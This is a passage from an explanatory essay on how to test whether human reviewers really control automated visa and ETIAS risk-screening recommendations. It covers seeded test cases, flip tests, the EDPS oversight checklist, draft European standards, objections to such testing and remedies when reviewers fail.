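Comparing individuals fairly takes far more cases. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. In the earlier periods, about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. Reaching those two levels took an average of 214 and 481 images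 per screener, respectively.

Suppose the visa service adds 600 test cases a year, 400 with wrong recommendations and 200 with correct ones, which together make up about 3% of the queue. Each of the eight reviewers sees 50 of the wrong recommendations. That is enough to notice a reviewer who catches only 35% of them, but far too few to rank the other reviewers or decide their bonuses.

Reviewing the test cases would add a tolerable amount of work, about 6% on top of the 6,667 hours that the real cases need. At 20 minutes each, the 600 seeded cases would take 200 hours, and the 600 reviews in the flip and blind tests would take another 200. Preparing the files would take additional time. The service has to include all of this work in its staffing, or the tests will shorten the reviews they are supposed to measure.

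### The EDPS checklist and the draft standards

The most detailed official list of such controls is the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026. It gives EU institutions a way to assess how mature their own oversight is. Several items correspond directly to the visa service's specification:

- a maximum workload for each shift, with no other tasks during oversight work
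- authority to "stop the line" when operators suspect a systemic problem, without fear of reprisal
- regular tests of operators without the system's support
- planted anomalies, with a record of how accurately and quickly operators respond
- performance indicators such as the error detection rate and the override frequency
- samples of decision logs, for instance 10% of the total, and an independent outside audit

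In its checklist, the EDPS also says organisations should re-evaluate the oversight procedure whenever they update the system, since a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. It suggests cool-down periods after demanding decisions and a documented way to settle disagreements between reviewers.

The main weakness of the EDPS checklist is that it sets almost no thresholds. An office can have a workload quota of 200 cases a shift and still tick the relevant box. The 10% sample is only an example, and a fixed percentage is a poor way to get a precise result. For the visa service, 10% means 2,000 decisions, which is probably more than it needs, while for a consulate with 150 decisions it means 15, too few to establish much. The EDPS states that the list is not a formal compliance tool. It is addressed to EU bodies, including Frontex and eu-LISA, and not to the national offices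 that will refuse ETIAS applications.

The EDPS adds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into operation until it is fixed. Applied literally, this would rule out most risk screening, because careful reviewers of a rare risk will dismiss nearly every flag. The principle works well for software that recommends refusals, but software that only selects files for a closer look is better judged by whether the benefit of the correct flags justifies the delay and intrusion for everyone else. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the checklist, is more flexible and advises organisations with high override rates to find out whether the cause is the software's calibration, the difficulty of the task, the training or the interface.

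Technical standards could eventually supply the missing detail. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. As the European Ombudsman explains, following these standards gives a "presumption of conformity", so a developer that meets one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

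No finished standard on human oversight exists under the Act. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described the measures to speed up the work as exceptional and temporary. AESIA's guide from December 2025 refers to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, but that draft has since been split. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for comment in May and covers only logging, which matters for record audits. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, followed on 7 August and was open for public comment until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN.

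The oversight draft goes beyond the wording of Article 14 in promising ways. DIN's published table of contents for the draft has headings for testing for automation bias, the time available to react, overload, and the independence of the people who check biometric identifications. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. However, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* says the document is not specific to any sector and is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is unlikely to set a limit on how many visa files an officer may handle in a day.

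ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies, have been working on ISO/IEC 42105, which Langer and colleagues listed in April 2025 as a committee draft, an early stage. For now, a border authority that wants figures will have to set its own.

### Objections to the tests

People behave differently when they know they are being tested. The airport screeners knew about TIP, and their lower results in covert tests suggest that TIP scores overstate their performance, though unrealistic images could also explain the gap. An authority can reduce the problem by planting cases throughout the year instead of announcing a test week. It can also compare how long reviewers spend on seeded and ordinary files. If they spend 22 minutes on the seeded ones and nine on the others, they are recognising the tests, and the catch rate is not a valid measure of their usual work. Otherwise the score is best read as an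 upper limit, because an office that fails when its staff know about the tests is unlikely to do better when they aren't being tested.

Testing can also frighten reviewers, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring may make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. This is a good reason to judge the office by the results and use individual scores mainly for feedback. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their TIP scores. To do the same fairly, a visa service would need several years of seeded cases for each reviewer.

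The visa service's specification limits missed errors and wrongful reversals instead of setting a target for the override rate, so overriding decisions at random would not help an office pass. Managers could still cheat by planting easy errors in the test. To prevent this, an outside body should choose the test cases, retire those that almost everyone gets right, and keep the answers from the office being tested.

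A deeper difficulty is that nobody may know the correct answer. Langer and colleagues point out that some legal requirements, such as fairness, lack a clear "ground truth", and a visa service never learns what a refused applicant would have done. Seeded cases avoid this problem by testing only for errors of fact, such as a mistaken identity or a misread document. Flip tests are not limited to such errors because they need no correct answer. They rely only on the principle that a reviewer's decision on a clear file should not depend on which recommendation the reviewer saw.

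Neither test can show that a judgement about future behaviour was right. To check that, the service could approve a random sample of applicants whom its reviewers wanted to refuse over doubts about their return, and count how many overstay. If 15 of 300 do, 95% of those refusals would have kept out people who would have gone home on time. Ministers would probably dislike the idea, and it would be reckless to include applicants with a specific security alert. But it would show how often such applicants leave on time, which the service can't observe when it refuses them, and everyone in the sample would be better off than if refused.

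Agencies may also assess themselves. The EDPS checklist is a self-assessment, and an agency that has promised Parliament human control has little incentive to report that it is missing. Aviation security offers a partial model for outside testing. The contractor QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes how the company manages the threat items for UK airports and reviews the resulting images on behalf of the aviation regulator and the transport ministry. The airports therefore don't decide alone how hard their tests are. A contractor that depends on government business is less independent than a court or a data protection authority, so the results of border tests should also go to a body that the border agency neither pays nor appoints.

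### When reviewers fail

The right response depends on why the reviewers failed. If reviewers who don't see the software's recommendation do well and those who see it do badly, the service should redesign the screen, for example by showing the recommendation later. If both groups do badly, it should try more time, better documents or more training. It should then test again, because a plausible fix may not work. In the meantime, the software should not recommend refusals. One redesign and one new test within six months seems a reasonable limit, because without one the authority could keep promising improvements and never have to stop using the software.

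If the redesign fails too, the service should withdraw the software from these decisions. Green would demand evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts an algorithm, and it would be odd to apply a lower standard after a test has shown that oversight fails. Without triage, though, reviewers would have to spread their time over all applications or pick some at random. Removing a flawed indicator may also be enough.

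The remaining option is to admit that the decision is automated. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, lets organisations either involve people meaningfully and consistently or make decisions without that involvement and apply the legal safeguards then required. In its recruitment example, a manager may weigh up the successful candidate's profile carefully but reject another with a click because of a low automated score. Visa offices could easily do the same, examining some applicants' cases carefully and deciding the rest with a click.

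Admitting that a decision is automated is more honest than having a reviewer without real control sign it, and it can give the applicant stronger rights to an explanation and to challenge the decision. But the law does not always allow automated refusals. The ETIAS regulation prohibits them when they are based on a risk indicator, so the authorities would have to redesign the process or drop the indicator. Where the law allows automated refusals, the main safeguard is usually a human who reconsiders the case on request. This helps the applicant very little if that person is one of the reviewers who failed the test, so the people who hear these challenges should have to pass the same tests first.

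A failed test also casts doubt on earlier decisions. If 6,000 of the visa service's 20,000 recommendations were wrong and its reviewers caught only 40% of them, the service wrongly refused 3,600 people in a year. It should write to everyone it refused on the software's recommendation since the last successful test and offer each a free review by someone who has passed the test.
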